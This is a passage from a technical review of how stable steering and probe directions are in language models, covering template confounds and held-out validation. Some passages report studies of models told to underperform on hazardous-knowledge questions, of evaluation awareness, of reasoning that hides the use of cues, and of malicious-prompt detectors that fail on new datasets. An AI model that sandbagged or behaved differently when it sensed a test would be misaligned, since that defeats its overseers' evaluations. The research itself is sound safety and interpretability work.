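Fast convergence could come from either an unwanted $u$ or a stronger $v$. A clear instruction could well make the model represent the behaviour more strongly, which would also lower the noise ratio. If this were the main effect, the two fastest prompt types should agree well with each other and probably steer better than the rest. Their cosine is at most 0.44, and no prompt type clearly steered better than the others. This suggests that much of what the instructions and examples add is specific to the prompt. Writing ten different instructions for each behaviour and measuring how well their directions agree would show how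 much.

### Changing the wording but not the format

Braun's prompt types differ in structure as well as wording. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of the prompts, and their directions were much more stable. They studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Their safety filter stores a direction for each of about a hundred concepts, such as "knife" and "gasoline", and weakens the most dangerous ones when their combined strength passes a threshold.

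Wen and colleagues tested for template effects by relearning each direction from separate families of sentences, such as "move the knife to …" and "pick up the knife and …". Directions for the same concept under different templates were much more similar than directions for different concepts under one template. The choice of family also made little difference to the finished filter. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time with one family and 8.7% with another, and the robot completed 75.6% and 74.9% of its ordinary tasks, respectively.

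The comparison with other concepts shows that the concept affects the direction more than the wording does. But this is an easy case, because every sentence about knives contains the word "knife", whereas prompts about honesty or corrigibility may share no key word. Each direction is also the first principal component of the activations for one concept (the axis along which they vary most) rather than a mean difference, so there are no negative prompts to introduce unintended differences.

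Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied a less concrete concept. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option and checked whether their written reasoning acknowledged the cue. The four cues were an appeal to a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a hint about exploiting the grader, and an unethical insider tip. They computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation over responses that ignored the cue from the mean over responses that acknowledged it. In this setup, the cue corresponds to the template and the question to the topic.

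The results for Gemma-3 12B, the only one of the three models in which steering reliably increased acknowledgement, were mixed:

| Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Professor and insider tip | 0.82 |
| Professor and metadata | 0.65 |
| Metadata and insider tip | 0.49 |
| Grader hint and each of the other three | −0.20 to −0.13 |
| Science questions (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), professor cue | 0.78 |
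| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) and each of those two, professor cue | 0.15 and 0.04 |

Nguyen and colleagues also report that a direction computed from all three datasets pooled has a cosine of 0.72 with the MMLU direction and 0.91 with the GPQA direction. These two cosines are less informative than the 0.78 because the pooled data include the questions used to compute the MMLU and GPQA directions.

Each direction came from the layer where a probe best detected acknowledgement, which was layer 7 for the grader hint, layer 3 for the reasoning puzzles, and between 10 and 41 for the rest. A model can represent the same thing differently at different layers, so a low cosine between directions from different layers is hard to interpret. The grader hint and the reasoning puzzles may be outliers more because of depth than wording. The high cosine of 0.82 is more informative because the two directions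 are similar despite coming from layers 15 and 41.

The directions agreed much better when all four cues used the same middle layer. The average cosine between cues was 0.88 in both Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 4B and 0.71 in Qwen-3.5 9B, even though the two smaller models had shown no consistent agreement before. But Nguyen and colleagues also computed these directions from templated completions that either acknowledged or ignored the cue, instead of from the models' own responses. If the completions for different cues share much of their wording, they add the same $u$ to all four directions and raise the cosines. Comparing directions from the models' own responses at one common layer would separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the completions.

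### Halves that share no speaker

Shared material can also make the directions for different concepts agree more. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, showed this for emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli fed the model recordings of ten people speaking in angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral voices. Each emotion's direction is the mean activation on its recordings minus the mean on neutral ones. The speaker is the nuisance variable here, as the template is for text.

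Kuli first built every direction from all ten speakers and then from two halves of five speakers each, so that no voice was in both halves. The cosines between different emotions fell by roughly a third. The disjoint halves also gave a cosine for each emotion with itself:

- "Angry" agreed with itself at 0.65 and with "surprise" at 0.60.
- "Happy" agreed with itself at 0.60 and with "surprise" at 0.59.
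- "Sad" agreed with itself much better than with any other emotion, by a margin of 0.58.

The angry direction from one group of speakers was almost as close to the other group's surprised direction as to that group's angry direction. A random split of the recordings would probably have hidden this, just as a random split of the 5 by 100 grid hides the template error.

Kuli attributes the drop of a third to shared speaker identity, but two other factors contribute. First, directions from five speakers are noisier than directions from ten. If speakers are independent, a self-agreement of 0.65 with five speakers per half would rise to about 0.79 with ten, so the smaller sample alone would lower the cosines by about 17%. Second, all the emotions in the ten-speaker version subtract the same neutral recordings, so any peculiarity of those recordings affects every direction. The disjoint halves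 use neutral recordings from different people, which also removes this overlap.

Correcting for noise makes the "angry" and "surprise" directions look even more alike. Their self-agreements are in the low 0.60s, so their measured cosine of 0.60 corrects to about 0.93. More speakers would therefore make both directions more precise without separating them much. The steering results fit this. When Kuli steered with the angry direction, an emotion classifier gave the speech an average probability of 0.18 for "angry" and 0.33 for "happy". The surprise direction also produced more happiness than surprise, while the sad direction produced mostly sadness.

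A probe trained on the model's layer 24 activations classified speech as angry, happy or surprised with 68% accuracy for speakers who were not in its training data, compared with 33% for guessing. The activations therefore do contain the distinction, but the mean difference from neutral speech mostly captured what the three emotions have in common.

A test of whether a direction depends on a nuisance factor must compare two halves of the data that differ in that factor, because anything the halves share can raise their agreement. For example, the halves need different templates to test the effect of wording, or different topics to test the effect of topic. The comparison should also include another concept, because an agreement of 0.65 between the halves is reassuring if agreement with the nearest other concept is 0.07, but worrying if it is 0.60.

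Braun and colleagues used the same questions for every prompt type, so the directions being compared differ in template but not in topic. Sharing questions can only have raised the cosines, so the prompt types disagree, if anything, slightly more than the reported cosines indicate. The increase is probably small, since at a noise ratio of 31 and 250 pairs, identical noise in both directions would raise a true cosine of zero to only 0.11.

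### Different directions, similar steering

Despite these differences, Braun's seven directions steered about equally well on average, and the correlations between their effects across the 36 datasets were often above 0.8. The test questions had the same format regardless of which prompt type had produced the direction.

The results were much less consistent across individual questions. Some prompt types helped and hurt similar sets of questions, but others differed. The direction from five examples alone had a negative rank correlation with many of the others, so it tended to work best on the questions where they worked worst. For every prompt type, steering backfired on 29% to 43% of the questions.

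One reading is that cosine similarity overstates the disagreement. Let $g_i$ describe how sensitive the model's answer to question $i$ is to a small change in each number of the activation. Steering with $v + u_A$ changes the answer score by about

$$g_i \cdot v + g_i \cdot u_A ,$$

and steering with $v + u_B$ has the same first term. The cosine counts every part of $u_A$ and $u_B$, whether or not it affects the answer. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, most of a long $u$ can point in directions to which the answer is almost insensitive. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.1 could then have nearly the same effect.

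Braun found that the two vectors can have different effects on the same question, whereas the simplest form of this reading predicts nearly the same effect. The reading fits better if $g_i \cdot u_A$ is positive on some questions and negative on others, so that it roughly cancels in the average over a dataset but still changes the individual results. The prompt types would then agree on datasets because of $v$ and disagree on single questions because of $u_A$ and $u_B$.

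The directions may instead work through different components of the model. Braun favours a similar explanation, describing the prompt types as "alternative linear approximations of the same nonlinear target behavior". If a behaviour has no single direction, each prompt type may give a different direction that only partly produces it. That would explain the negative correlations between questions more naturally.

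Related methods give this reading some support. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) examines function vectors, which represent a task the model has inferred from examples and cause the model to perform it. For the same concept, function vectors from open-ended questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions. The paper also identifies other vectors that were more stable across formats. Both kinds are made from the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. At least for these methods, then, a vector's stability and its effect on the output are separate properties.

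Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when they also trained vectors by optimisation. The trained vectors were almost perpendicular to the mean-difference ones, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value, yet had similar effects. However, the team measured these cosines on the science questions, where steering Gemma-3 12B increased acknowledgement by only about 6 percentage points (± 9), so the effects may look similar only because both are small. The direction from the reasoning puzzles is a better example, because it had a cosine of only 0.04 with the general-knowledge direction and still increased acknowledgement on general-knowledge questions, where steering worked best.

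The two directions in that example came from different layers, 3 and 10, which complicates the comparison. The layers in between may turn a vector added at layer 3 into something much closer to the layer 10 direction. Comparing the activations that each vector produces at a later layer would test this.

The correlation across datasets is also weaker evidence than it looks. Some datasets may be easy to steer with any reasonable vector, for instance because the model is close to undecided on many of the questions. All seven prompt types would then do well on the same datasets, even if they had little else in common. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that a vector's effect depended mainly on where they tested it and hardly on where it came from. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the correlation is due to the datasets. Kuli tried four random directions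 in Moshi, and they left the emotion of the speech almost unchanged.

Vector length also affects the comparison, because Braun added the raw averages without rescaling them. In the earlier example, the vector with the instruction has length 3.2 and the one without it has length 1, but both move the activation by 1 along $v$. Rescaled to length 1, the vector with the instruction would move it by only 0.32. Prompt types that steer equally well with unscaled vectors could therefore differ if their vectors had the same length.

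A more decisive experiment would split each of the seven directions into the part it shares with the others and the part specific to its prompt type, then steer with each part separately. If only the shared part works, the cosines overstate the disagreement. The prompt types do use different routes if the specific parts work too. Kuli tried a similar split on the emotion directions. Removing half of their shared part from the angry direction raised the probability of "angry" from 0.18 to 0.29, but removing all of it cut the probability to 0.02.

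## Testing a direction on templates and topics left out

Comparing directions from different templates shows how much the wording matters, but not whether a direction built from several templates will work with a new one. To test that, researchers build the direction from some of the pairs and try it on the rest. The result depends heavily on which pairs they hold out.

### Two ways to form the folds

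A *fold* is the part of the data set aside in one round of testing. In *leave-one-template-out* validation, a fold contains every pair that uses one template. In *held-out topic* validation, it contains every pair on one topic or group of topics. The steps are otherwise the same:

1. Sort the pairs into folds by template or by topic, and keep both members of a pair together.
2. Set one fold aside and average the difference vectors of the remaining pairs.
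3. Choose the layer and the steering strength from the remaining pairs only.
4. On the fold set aside, measure three things: the cosine between the direction and the fold's own mean difference, how well the direction separates positive from negative texts, and how much it changes the output when added.
5. Repeat this for every fold, and report each result as well as the average.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this design with eight scenario types instead of templates. It fits its probes and builds its directions on seven types and tests them on the eighth.

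Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Someone who tries all 32 layers on the left-out fold and reports the best one has used that fold to build the direction. An inner loop is safer. It leaves out each of the remaining templates in turn and picks the layer that does best on average.

An ordinary random split of the remaining pairs is a poor substitute for that inner loop, because the layer that does best on familiar data can do much worse on new data. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to recognise when a passage contradicts what the model remembers, then applied them to claims the model had extracted from biographies containing a false year. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On familiar data, layer 20 was more accurate than layer 28 (0.88 against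 0.82). Layer 20 had an AUROC of only 0.63 at telling claims that restored the true year from claims that copied the false one, while layer 28 had 0.98.

### One fold of the formal-tone grid

Suppose we test the formal-tone direction on pair C4, which asks for advice about a school trip in either polite sentences or slang. The strictest test leaves out both template C and topic 4:

| Template | 1: parcel | 2: boiler | 3: interview | 4: school trip |
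|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** formal / casual email | build | build | build | unused |
| **B:** judge / teenager | build | build | build | unused |
| **C:** polite sentences / slang | unused | unused | unused | test |

A4 and B4 share the test pair's topic, and C1 to C3 share its template, so none of them can go into the direction.

In this example, each difference vector has three numbers. The first is formality, which is 2 in every pair. The second depends on the template and is 0 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. The third depends on the topic and is 1, 2, 0 and −1 for topics 1 to 4. The vector for pair C4 is therefore (2, −1, −1). The next table tests four directions on this pair.

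| Left out of the direction | Pairs used | Mean difference | Cosine with C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C4 itself | 11 | (2, 0.45, 0.64) | 0.55 |
| All of topic 4 | 9 | (2, 0.33, 1) | 0.48 |
| All of template C | 8 | (2, 1, 0.5) | 0.45 |
| Both | 6 | (2, 1, 1) | 0.33 |

The first row shows the result of a random split. Its cosine is higher because the other pairs already contain some of the features specific to template C and topic 4. The last row corresponds to a user who brings both new wording and a new subject.

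The other two measures look better than the cosine in that row. Projecting C4's difference vector onto the direction gives a positive value, 0.82, so the formal text scores above the casual one and the classification is correct. Steering would also work fairly well if only the first number affects the output. Scaled to length 1, the direction has a formality component of 0.82, so it gives 82% of the push that a pure formality direction would.

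Leaving out a template and a topic at once requires 50 folds in the 5 by 100 grid, with the questions sorted into ten groups of ten. Each fold builds the direction from 360 pairs, tests it on 10, and leaves 130 unused.

### What a random split leaks

If we set aside a random fifth of the pairs in the grid of 5 templates by 100 questions, each test pair still shares its template with about 80 of the remaining pairs and its question with about three. The test then covers new combinations of familiar templates and questions.

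Grouping the folds helps only if the groups match what is being tested. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) studies how models represent demographic groups, using sentences that combine a frame with a profession, trait or activity. It keeps each combination in one fold, along with both members of every pair. This is stricter than a random split, but 44 professions each occur in five frames, so when one combination is in the test fold, the training data can still contain the same frame and the same profession in other combinations. Testing the effect of wording would require leaving out a whole frame.

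A worse leak occurs when the two members of a pair end up on different sides of the train-test split. Yen found that separating pairs lowered a probe's accuracy at layer 8 from 0.56 to 0.244, well below guessing. Each test text was a near-copy of a training text with the opposite label.

The same thing would happen to a mean difference. Suppose the $n$ positive texts used to compute the direction include the positive member of pair $i$, while its negative partner is used only for testing. The pair's context $b_i$ then adds $b_i/n$ to the direction, and nothing cancels it. The partner's activation is $b_i$, so its dot product with the mean difference rises by $\lVert b_i\rVert^2/n$, which pushes a negative text towards the positive side. The context is often much larger than the concept, so the error can be serious even when $n$ is fairly large.

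Leakage doesn't always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests probes that detect corrupted reasoning, using both ordinary folds and folds that keep all variants of a problem together. The AUROC differed by at most 0.003 in each of five models, but detection was nearly perfect either way, so there was little room for a difference.

How much the topic matters depends on the concept. In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) compared how probes did on topics seen in training and topics left out, using arguments about eight issues such as gun control. Across eight language models, leaving the test topics out of training lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) by an average of 0.5 points for parts of speech, 4.5 for names, and 11 for whether the argument was for or against. Concepts like honesty or sycophancy are probably closer to the last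 case, since what counts as an example of them depends on the topic.

### What each measure can miss

The cosine has a ceiling below 1 even for a perfect direction. Suppose there are $T$ templates, each with many topics, and write $\tau = \sigma_T^2/\lVert v\rVert^2$ for the template variance relative to the squared length of the true mean. The direction from $T-1$ templates and the left-out template's own direction have only $v$ in common, so

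$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\tau)\left(1+\frac{\tau}{T-1}\right)}} .$$

In the earlier example, where directions from different templates have a cosine of 0.4 with each other ($\tau = 1.5$), the expected cosine with a left-out template is 0.54 when five templates are used. With unlimited templates it rises to only 0.63, because even $v$ doesn't capture the effects specific to the left-out template. A moderate cosine therefore doesn't necessarily mean the direction is poor. Shared topics can also raise the cosine, which is another reason to leave out both templates and topics.

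Classification can fail or succeed for trivial reasons. For example, a new template can shift all of a probe's scores, putting every text on the same side of the natural cutoff, midway between the positive and negative averages. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the scores rank the texts.

However, a high AUROC can mean little on an easy test. When Yen scored 170 claims with random directions at layer 28, the middle 95% of the AUROCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91. Noël found that the number of words in each prompt separated the two classes in a standard test set for evaluation awareness with an AUROC of 0.993. Any direction that picks up the format of the prompts can do well on such a set.

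Noël suggests a useful baseline, which is to flip the sign of each difference vector at random before averaging:

$$d_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i d_i, \qquad s_i = \pm 1 .$$

This keeps the prompts and the method but removes the label that gives the direction its meaning. On an earlier study's pairs, directions built this way reached 70% to 116% of the study's published scores. Those scores measured only how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer. A validation score should also show whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5, because otherwise a direction that ranks every text backwards gets a perfect score.

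A steering test is closest to what many users want from a direction, but a null result can mean only that the steering strength was wrong. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built mean-difference directions from six datasets in Llama 3.3 70B. The best had an AUROC of 0.83 on the test set that Noël later examined, and some also classified prompts from other sources well. For the steering test, they told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the directions restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a note about deployment at the end of the prompt restored 83%.

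The directions may have detected something that doesn't control the behaviour. But the researchers normalised the directions and tried strengths only up to 1, which may be small compared with the model's activations. They also chose the layers and the classification cutoff on the test set, so the 0.83 is somewhat inflated.

### Truth directions

The most thorough tests of this kind concern truth directions, which separate activations on true statements from activations on false ones. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell the two apart in 2023, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that the classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. Marks and Tegmark reported linear truth directions that also worked on new topics and sentence structures. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler then explained the negation failure with two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses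 when the sentence contains "not".

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested for the negation problem in eight Llama models. For each of six topics, such as cities or chemical symbols, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient standard. The probes failed on all six topics in both Llama 2 7B models and succeeded on four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. Only the instruction-tuned 70B model succeeded on all six.

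The mean difference was one of the four probe types, and all four performed about equally well from Llama 2 13B Chat upwards. This suggests that results from trained probes can be a reasonable guide to mean-difference directions in more capable models, at least for truth.

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". All four probe types passed in Llama 3.1 8B. But the joined statements reused facts from the training data, so this tested a new sentence form on familiar topics.

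Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, later varied the prompt around the statement. They trained logistic probes, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, on simple facts, counting problems and arithmetic. One template contained only the statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Four others put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before the statement and the word "Answer:" after it.

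Probes from the bare statements had a low cosine with probes from the question templates in the early and middle layers, and for simple facts the two were almost perpendicular. Probes from differently worded question templates, however, were closely aligned with one another. The bare-statement probes also lost accuracy on the question format. The loss was sharp for simple facts but confined to certain layers, consistently large for most of the counting problems, and smaller for arithmetic.

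The direction probably depends a lot on whether the model is about to answer, and the question itself doesn't seem to be the main cause of the low cosine. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the probes agreed closely with those from the bare statements. When they replaced the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright" and kept "Answer:", the cosine was still low at most layers, though not as low as with a real question. Braun suggested a similar explanation for the low cosines between prompt types with and without an appended answer.

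The negation results show that a direction can work well on familiar statements and fail on a new template. From layer 4 on, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" was close to 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. A direction that detects whether the city and country belong together would produce this result, because they belong together in true affirmative statements but not in true negated ones.

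The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 for the 8B models, which are within this transition, so their partial failures there may come from the choice of layer as well as from the model.

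### Leaving out whole datasets

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, applied leave-one-out testing to entire datasets. They trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. They then left out each dataset in turn, and accuracy depended heavily on which dataset was left out. The table shows six of the folds for two kinds of probe.

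| Left-out dataset | Content | Linear probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | harmless instructions | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% malicious | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| BIPIA | 95% malicious | 40.4% | 36.7% |
| InjecAgent | all malicious | 100.0% | 56.1% |
| xLAM | harmless tool use | 7.3% | 99.5% |
| APIGen-MT | harmless tool use | 0.4% | 2.8% |

The standard deviation of accuracy across the 29 folds was 0.25 to 0.30, depending on the probe. David and colleagues contrast this with 0.01 under ordinary cross-validation. The two numbers aren't on the same scale, because the 0.01 seems to be a spread in AUROC, measured in percentage points. The difference is still large, but its exact size is unclear.

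The accuracies also mix two kinds of failure, a badly placed cutoff and poor ranking. In 22 of the 29 folds, the prompts were all malicious or all harmless, and the cutoff was fixed in advance. The linear probe called almost every APIGen-MT prompt malicious, which could happen just because long tool-use conversations raise all the scores. In the seven mixed folds, which test the ranking, the linear probe's AUROC averaged 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.16. So the ranking got worse too, though less than the lowest accuracies suggest. These results are for trained probes. A mean difference might do better or worse, but it would also tend to pick up features of particular datasets.

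Some of the high scores may overstate how well the linear probe generalizes. The probe scored above 99% on two collections of harmless Python tasks, but the paper lists the same source repository for both. Leaving one collection out of training is a weak test if the other contains similar material.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) found a comparable drop, also with trained probes, when predicting language learners' proficiency from their essays. Leaving out one of nine essay collections at a time lowered the average agreement with human ratings from 0.587 to 0.379, where 1 is perfect. The probes' advantage over a simple model that used only essay, sentence and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what they had added beyond length didn't carry over to the left-out collections.

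### Tests of averaged directions

Few published studies apply leave-one-template-out testing to mean-difference directions. Most related studies build a direction in one setting and apply it in another.

Tan and colleagues did this in 2024 for 40 datasets. They built each vector from multiple-choice questions with an ordinary prompt, or with a system message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They then steered the model on other questions after adding a user instruction for or against the behaviour. Their measure of transfer compares a vector from setting A with one built in the test setting B:

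$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)},$$

where $s$ is the same slope that Braun used to measure steerability. A value of 1 means that the transferred vector works as well as the local one. The ratio is unstable when the local vector hardly works, so they dropped cases with a small denominator.

Datasets that steered well under the ordinary prompt also tended to steer well under the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama 2 7B and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B. Steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. The correlation doesn't capture this loss, because it would be just as high if every vector lost half its effect. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between settings in which the unsteered model behaved similarly, which is inconvenient because people usually steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do. The change of template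 was fairly mild, since the multiple-choice format stayed the same throughout.

Later work made larger changes and got worse results. Hao and colleagues' vectors had little effect on questions in new formats. Yen also tried a mean-difference direction on the biography claims, and its AUROC ranged from 0.19 to 0.92 depending on the layer. Opiełka and colleagues built vectors from open-ended English prompts, French prompts and multiple-choice prompts, then tested all three on the same kind of open-ended task. Function vectors had a larger effect when the formats matched but often lost it when they didn't. Function vectors average activations rather than differences, so the comparison with mean-difference directions is indirect.

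Noël came closest to a full test by scoring 36 directions, each from a different wrapper, on one set of prompts. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15. A researcher who used only one wrapper could have concluded that larger models are either more aware or less aware of being tested, depending on the wrapper.

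The same 36 wrappers could also be used for leave-one-template-out testing. Because they reuse six framings on each side, leaving out one wrapper still leaves ten of the other 35 that contain one of its framings. A clean test has to drop those ten as well and build the direction from the remaining 25.

### Few folds and shared templates

Five templates give only five folds, so the average accuracy is uncertain. If accuracy varied across templates as much as it did across the datasets in *Latent Undertow*, the 95% interval for the average would extend about 0.3 to 0.4 on either side with five folds, and about 0.1 with 29.

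Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are computed as if the folds were independent. With five templates, each direction uses four, and any two directions share three, so their template errors have a correlation of 0.75.

Having few templates also limits the sign-flipping baseline. For a test of wording, we should flip the signs of all pairs in a template together, since those pairs are not independent. Five templates allow only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

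More folds don't help if all the templates have the same flaw. Poulis and colleagues used four question templates and one bare statement. With only the question templates, leaving out each in turn would have made the direction look almost independent of wording, because those four agree closely. Including the bare statement reveals the dependence on wording. Templates from one author or one language model carry the same risk, and Robertson and colleagues' five templates per concept all came from GPT-5. Leaving out one author's templates at a time would be a stronger test than leaving out one template at a time.

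Some shared flaws can be measured directly. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a method that predicts the activations from features such as the source dataset, the number of answer options and the text length. It then subtracts the prediction and checks whether a probe still finds the concept in what is left. The same check would work for contrast pairs if, for example, the positive members tend to be longer. The method removes only the linear effects of the features someone has listed.

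### When a fold fails

If a fold fails, the direction does not work for that template or topic at that layer and with that cutoff or strength, but the model may still represent the concept there. A useful next step is to build a direction from half of the failed fold and test it on the other half.

If the direction under test fails on a held-out fold but a direction computed from that fold works, the concept is there and the tested direction misses it. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on counting two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. If the fold's own direction also fails, the template may not bring out the concept or the model may be unable to do the task, so the result is little evidence about the tested direction. With "Is the following correct?" before the statement, even a probe trained on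 three-step arithmetic reached only 0.59 on new problems of the same kind.

An AUROC near 0.5 means that the direction doesn't usefully rank the examples in the fold. An AUROC near 0 means that it ranks them strongly but with the wrong sign, which usually points to a specific confound like the city and country match. If the AUROC is high but the accuracy is low, the direction may be fine and only the cutoff is wrong.

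When a direction fails on a held-out template, the obvious fix is to add that template to the contrast pairs and recompute the direction. That template can then no longer serve as a test, so checking the fix requires a template that hasn't been used yet.

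## Whether more template diversity keeps helping

Adding a failed template to the contrast pairs should make the direction a little less dependent on any one wording. Whether the tenth or fiftieth template still helps depends on how much the templates' unintended effects differ from one another.

### The cancellation argument

In the earlier notation, the average over $T$ templates, each with many topics, is

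$$\bar d = v + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t .$$

If the $a_t$ point in unrelated directions, they cancel and the average approaches $v$. For this to work, three things have to be true:

1. The template effects vary from one template to the next.
2. They average to zero over the templates one cares about.
3. New templates bring new effects and aren't near-copies of old ones.

Averaging over more templates doesn't cancel an effect that they all share. Opiełka and colleagues built a function vector from 50 multiple-choice prompts about antonyms and added it while Llama 3.1 70B completed a prompt ending in "salty". The vector raised the probability of an opening bracket, which is part of the multiple-choice format, by 53 percentage points. A vector built from open-ended English prompts instead raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. More multiple-choice prompts would have made the estimate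 of the first vector more precise, but the vector would still have contained the bracket. With contrast pairs, a bracket that appears in both members mostly cancels. But if the formal text is longer than the casual text in every template, the direction will always contain some of the difference in length.

Template effects can also fail to average out as templates are added. Suppose four question templates all give the same truth direction, and a fifth template with only the bare statement gives a perpendicular direction of the same length. This slightly simplifies what Poulis and colleagues found for simple facts in the early and middle layers. The average over all five has a cosine of 0.97 with the question direction and 0.24 with the bare-statement direction. Adding five more question templates would lower the cosine with the bare-statement direction to 0.11. Doubling the number of templates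 this way would therefore make the direction worse for classifying bare statements. Giving the two formats equal weight would produce a cosine of 0.71 with each.

Templates written by a language model may be near-copies of each other. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) asked models for 2, 5 or 10 paraphrases of each template. The paraphrases had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.95 with the original text, and this changed little when models were asked for more of them. Text similarity doesn't measure similarity between activations, which small changes in wording sometimes affect greatly, but ten such paraphrases still probably don't provide ten unrelated template effects.

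Suppose the effects of any two templates have a correlation of $\rho$. By the same formula as the design effect for villages, $T$ templates then reduce the template error only as much as

$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{1 + (T-1)\rho}$$

independent ones would. This number can't exceed $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten templates count as 1.8 and a thousand count as just under 2.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to taking a majority vote over a model's repeated answers to a question. The answers tend to be right or wrong on the same questions, so on grade-school mathematics problems, 32 answers reached 96% to 98% of the ceiling. Using different prompt templates lowered the correlation between answers in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, but by only 16% on average, which raises the ceiling by about a fifth. Templates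 may differ more in their effect on a concept direction than on which questions a model gets right, but changing the wording doesn't guarantee independent errors.

### The number of templates

If the template effects do vary independently, we can reuse the convergence formula with templates in place of pairs. Let $c$ be the average cosine between directions from single templates, each averaged over enough topics to have settled. The noise ratio for templates is then $(1-c)/c$, and the average over $T$ templates has a cosine of

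$$\sqrt{\frac{cT}{1 + (T-1)c}}$$

with the *all-template direction*, the average over every template of the kind being sampled.

| Average cosine c between templates | 1 template | 5 templates | 10 templates | 50 templates | Templates needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 123 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 22 |
| 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2 |

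So five templates, the number in Robertson and colleagues' grids, could be plenty or far too few, depending on $c$. A third template adds little when $c$ is 0.86, but even the fiftieth still helps when $c$ is 0.07.

These numbers are only illustrative, because 0.07 and 0.86 are the lowest and highest cosines between Braun's seven prompt types, which aren't a random sample of templates. Noël's wrappers are closer to a sample of wordings. Those that shared no framing had an implied cosine of about 0.27, which would require about 25 templates.

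A high $c$ can also come from shared template effects, much as a repeated instruction makes pairs agree. With correlated effects,

$$c = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2 + \rho\,\sigma_T^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + \sigma_T^2}.$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1, the template variance is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Then $c$ is 0.84, and by the formula two templates are enough to find the all-template direction. However, that direction contains a shared template effect of squared length 3.2 and is about 61 degrees from $v$.

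### Three kinds of plateau

When the average stops changing as templates are added, it may have settled in one of three places:

- **The wanted direction.** The template effects have cancelled and one direction represents the concept on all topics.
- **A wrong direction.** The templates share a confound, such as length or answer format, which no amount of averaging removes.
- **A compromise.** The template effects have cancelled, but the concept's direction turns with the topic, so the average lies between the directions for different topics.

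All three look the same in a plot of cosine against the number of templates. The next table shows which comparisons distinguish them.

| The average has settled on | Random halves of the templates | Templates from another source or format | Different topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wanted direction | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| A wrong direction | Agree | Disagree | Usually agree |
| A compromise | Agree | Agree | Disagree |

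To detect a wrong direction, we need templates that are unlikely to share the confound. If one language model wrote the originals as instructions, the new ones might be questions, dialogues or stories by other authors. When we suspect a particular confound, we can measure it directly. For length, we could subtract activations on short texts from those on long texts that express the concept equally, and compute the cosine between this length direction and the concept direction. We can also steer with the direction and list the tokens whose probability rises most, which is how Opiełka and colleagues found the bracket.

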